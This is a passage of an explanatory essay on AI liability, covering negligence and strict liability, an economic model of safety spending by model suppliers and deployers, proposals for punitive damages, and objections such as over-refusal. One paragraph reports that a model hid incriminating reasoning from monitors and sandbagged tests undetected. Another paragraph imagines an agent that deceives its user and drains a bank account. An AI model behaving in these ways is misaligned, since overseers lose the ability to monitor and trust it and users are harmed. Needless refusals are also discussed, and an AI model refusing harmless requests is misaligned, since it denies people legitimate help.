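| Extended | $9 million | $5 million | $14 million |

Standard testing costs $3 million and prevents $12 million of harm, so a careful developer would do it. Extended testing costs $6 million more and prevents only $3 million more of harm, so the rule does not require it. A developer that does the standard tests owes nothing for the remaining $8 million of harm, which users bear. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm, however careful it was, but it would still choose standard testing because that has the lowest total cost.

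The choice of rule can determine whether the product is worth launching. If the chatbot earns $9 million a year before these costs, the developer makes $6 million under negligence but loses $2 million under strict liability. It would then have to raise the price, restrict the product to safer uses or abandon it. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that both rules encourage a company to be careful, but strict liability also makes it consider how much of an activity to do.

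Negligence also depends on the court knowing which precautions were available. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. A developer under strict liability gains from any precaution that prevents enough harm to justify its cost, including one that no plaintiff has heard of, so it has more reason to invent new ones. But it must also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

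### Tsoy's model of suppliers and deployers

Hand's rule considers one company at a time, while many chatbots involve a developer that supplies the model and several deployers that compete for customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much each of them would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. The deployers' cost per unit sold is:

c = a + b/n^β

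Here a is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when safety training is minimal, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. Accidents include toxic replies and unqualified advice, which cost the deployer money through penalties or damage to its reputation.

Take two identical deployers with a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5. Customers see their products as partial substitutes, with a substitutability, γ, of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The price each deployer can charge falls as either of them sells more. If q is the amount each sells per customer, the price is 1 − q − γq. When each chooses the most profitable quantity, given what the other sells, the result is:

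q = (1 − c) / (2 + γ)

Each deployer's profit, before access fees and spending on safety data, is then Mq², where M is the number of customers.

| Safety data, n | Cost per unit, c | Quantity, q | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.0400M |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.0576M |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.0676M |

Raising n from 1 to 4 increases each deployer's profit by 44% and lowers the price customers pay. Raising it from 4 to 16 takes four times as much additional data but increases profit by only 17%. A deployer therefore stops buying data when another unit would cost more than it earns.

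If only one of the two deployers raises n to 4, its profit rises by 60%, partly because it takes sales from its rival, whose profit falls by 13%. One of Tsoy's main results is that this competition leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

The supplier's safety training benefits every deployer, but the supplier earns money only through the access fees it negotiates with each of them. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that extra training costs the supplier $5 million and raises each of two deployers' profits by $4 million. If bargaining gives the supplier half of that $8 million gain, it receives $4 million and loses $1 million. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for the training, but they negotiate separately, after the supplier has decided how much to spend. With three deployers, the supplier would receive $6 million and go ahead, so wider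 use of a model can increase investment in its safety.

Tsoy concludes only that the supplier may underinvest, because in very competitive markets the supplier can also spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. The result relies on an approximation that holds when accident costs are small compared with the deployers' margins. In the example with two deployers, accident costs are too large for the approximation to hold, so the 44% can't be used to estimate the size of any shortfall.

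The basic model assumes a single supplier, identical deployers, and safety training that never makes the product less useful, so it leaves out over-refusal. It also assumes that only deployers pay for accidents, which fits a travel agency with a licensed chatbot better than ChatGPT, where OpenAI is both developer and deployer. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become steadily rarer as safety data grows. The results therefore can't show whether profit would lead a company to prevent an unprecedented disaster that would put it out of business.

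An extension of the model covers lawsuits against suppliers. If a law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the supplier, safety spending doesn't change, because the supplier charges higher fees. If the law adds new liability, safety spending rises if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the new costs mainly reduce profits, and everyone may spend less on safety. In practice, a supplier may not be able to pass on its costs so easily, for instance if its deployers are too poor to pay.

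### Harmful outputs and graver risks

People concerned about AI catastrophes disagree on whether work on harmful outputs helps. Supporters argue that, while mistakes are still survivable, companies learn to test models, fix what they find and delay launches. Companies use some of the same methods for both kinds of risk. Anthropic uses simulated users to test whether its models will help with biological weapons or reply inappropriately about self-harm. OpenAI trains Astra against automated attackers and tests the result on requests involving violence, cyberattacks and biology. OpenAI also concluded from GPT-4o that a company should distrust good metrics when experienced testers are uneasy, and that lesson would apply to a dangerous model too.

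Paul Christiano helped develop the training from human ratings that made chatbots less offensive. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, he published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. By alignment he means the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. Solving it would let each developer decide whether its model writes sexual content or discusses politics. He worried that if companies presented very cautious, inoffensive chatbots as alignment's main success, people annoyed by them would turn against alignment itself. His main reason for working on the problem was the risk that AI could cause human extinction. He still agreed with the supporters that practising on existing chatbots had value.

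The 2026 system cards give some support to his distinction. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, but OpenAI found it harder to monitor. It had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to hide, it could underperform in tests without being detected. Anthropic found weak evidence of a similar problem in Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. A company's model could therefore score almost perfectly on self-harm and child safety while the company becomes less able to tell what the model is doing. These results don't show that either change caused the other, and Astra was also better at staying within the limits it was given in OpenAI's tests.

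Companies have also prepared for catastrophes that have not yet cost them anything. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year. Most of these efforts were voluntary, so fear of lawsuits over chatbot conversations can't be the only reason for caution.

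Developers may also need to make different trade-offs for the two kinds of risk. Fable 5.1 refused very few harmless questions on most sensitive subjects. In biology, however, Anthropic accepted that its filters would block some legitimate requests to the earlier Fable 5 and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies this by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. A company guided only by past complaints would probably loosen those filters, because it would hear from frustrated biologists but not from the people the filters had protected.

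### Weil's case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants the law to make developers pay for risks they now have little financial reason to reduce. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence is too weak. A plaintiff usually has to identify a particular precaution that the developer failed to take, but nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, and the unreasonable act may have been releasing the model at all. He proposes that courts treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which already carries strict liability.

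Strict liability alone would not cover a catastrophe, because the company could never pay for one and the courts might not survive it. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In an invented example, a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the developer can also expect ten smaller accidents with the same underlying cause, courts could charge it for the catastrophe in advance by adding $1 million to the damages in each case.

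Most harmful outputs would not qualify for these extra damages because, like a racial slur, they reveal little about whether a model could cause a disaster. An agent that deceived its user and emptied a bank account to complete a task would be a better candidate. Weil's proposal would address part of Christiano's concern by linking the largest payments to the gravest risks. But courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule. They would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that.

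### Objections and replies

Stronger liability could increase over-refusal. A developer would pay for the harm its chatbot does but earn only part of the value of the good it does, since a user who avoids a dangerous drug interaction still pays only the ordinary subscription. The results for Fable 5.1 illustrate the trade-off. If one in 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects is harmful (an invented share) and real requests resemble the test prompts, claude.ai's system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers per million such requests and cause about 3,400 needless refusals, or 70 for each harmful answer prevented. That many refusals would be worth accepting to prevent an answer that helps someone kill himself, but not one that is merely rude.

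Supporters of liability can reply that better training has made both harmful answers and needless refusals rarer. Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than its recent predecessors, and OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. Developers also risk losing users to competitors if their chatbots refuse too much. But the companies chose the test prompts, and their results come from a period when US courts had not yet held a developer liable for a suicide, so they don't show how developers would behave after several large verdicts.

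Liability may also discourage testing, because plaintiffs can use the results. The Raines, for example, used OpenAI's automatic flags as part of their evidence against the company. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because plaintiffs would not have to prove what the company knew, and a company that pays for every accident benefits from finding faults early. Punitive damages would restore that incentive if they depended on knowledge of the danger. So far, fear of lawsuits has not stopped companies from publishing test results. Anthropic published its 60% result on self-harm in September 2026, when dozens of suits were pending against OpenAI. However, people outside these companies cannot tell how many tests they decided not to run.

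Large companies can pay legal costs more easily than small ones. A $10 million testing programme would take half the revenue of a startup with $20 million a year, but 0.02% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. Stronger liability could therefore leave only a few developers in the market. But exempting small companies would reward the riskiest of them, which may already be unable to pay damages. Insurance could spread small companies' costs, if insurers were willing to sell it to them.

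Other industries provide some evidence. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research, and very high costs with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell after suppliers of plastics for them suddenly faced much greater liability in the 1990s, even though the implant makers' own liability risk had not risen. A developer facing large claims might similarly refuse to supply its model to hospitals or mental health charities. Some patients would then lose a useful service, and others would turn to a general chatbot that nobody had adapted for them.

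Open-weight models are the hardest to fix after release. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy and remove the safety training. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within about a day, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies or add a system prompt or content filter to them. If a lawsuit later reveals a fault, damages can compensate the victims and influence the next release, but they can't stop the current model from causing more harm.

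Supporters reply that this is why the developer should have to consider the cost before publishing. If it could not pay for the harm, perhaps it should not release the weights. Liability would deter some dangerous releases, but also many harmless ones that let researchers study models and let small companies avoid depending on a few suppliers. It would have little effect on developers in countries whose courts do not enforce American judgments. Deployers are often easier to sue, and some could make an open model safer themselves. But Tsoy finds that deployers' products would generally end up with less safety training than products built on a supplier's model, because no supplier keeps adding training that all the deployers share.
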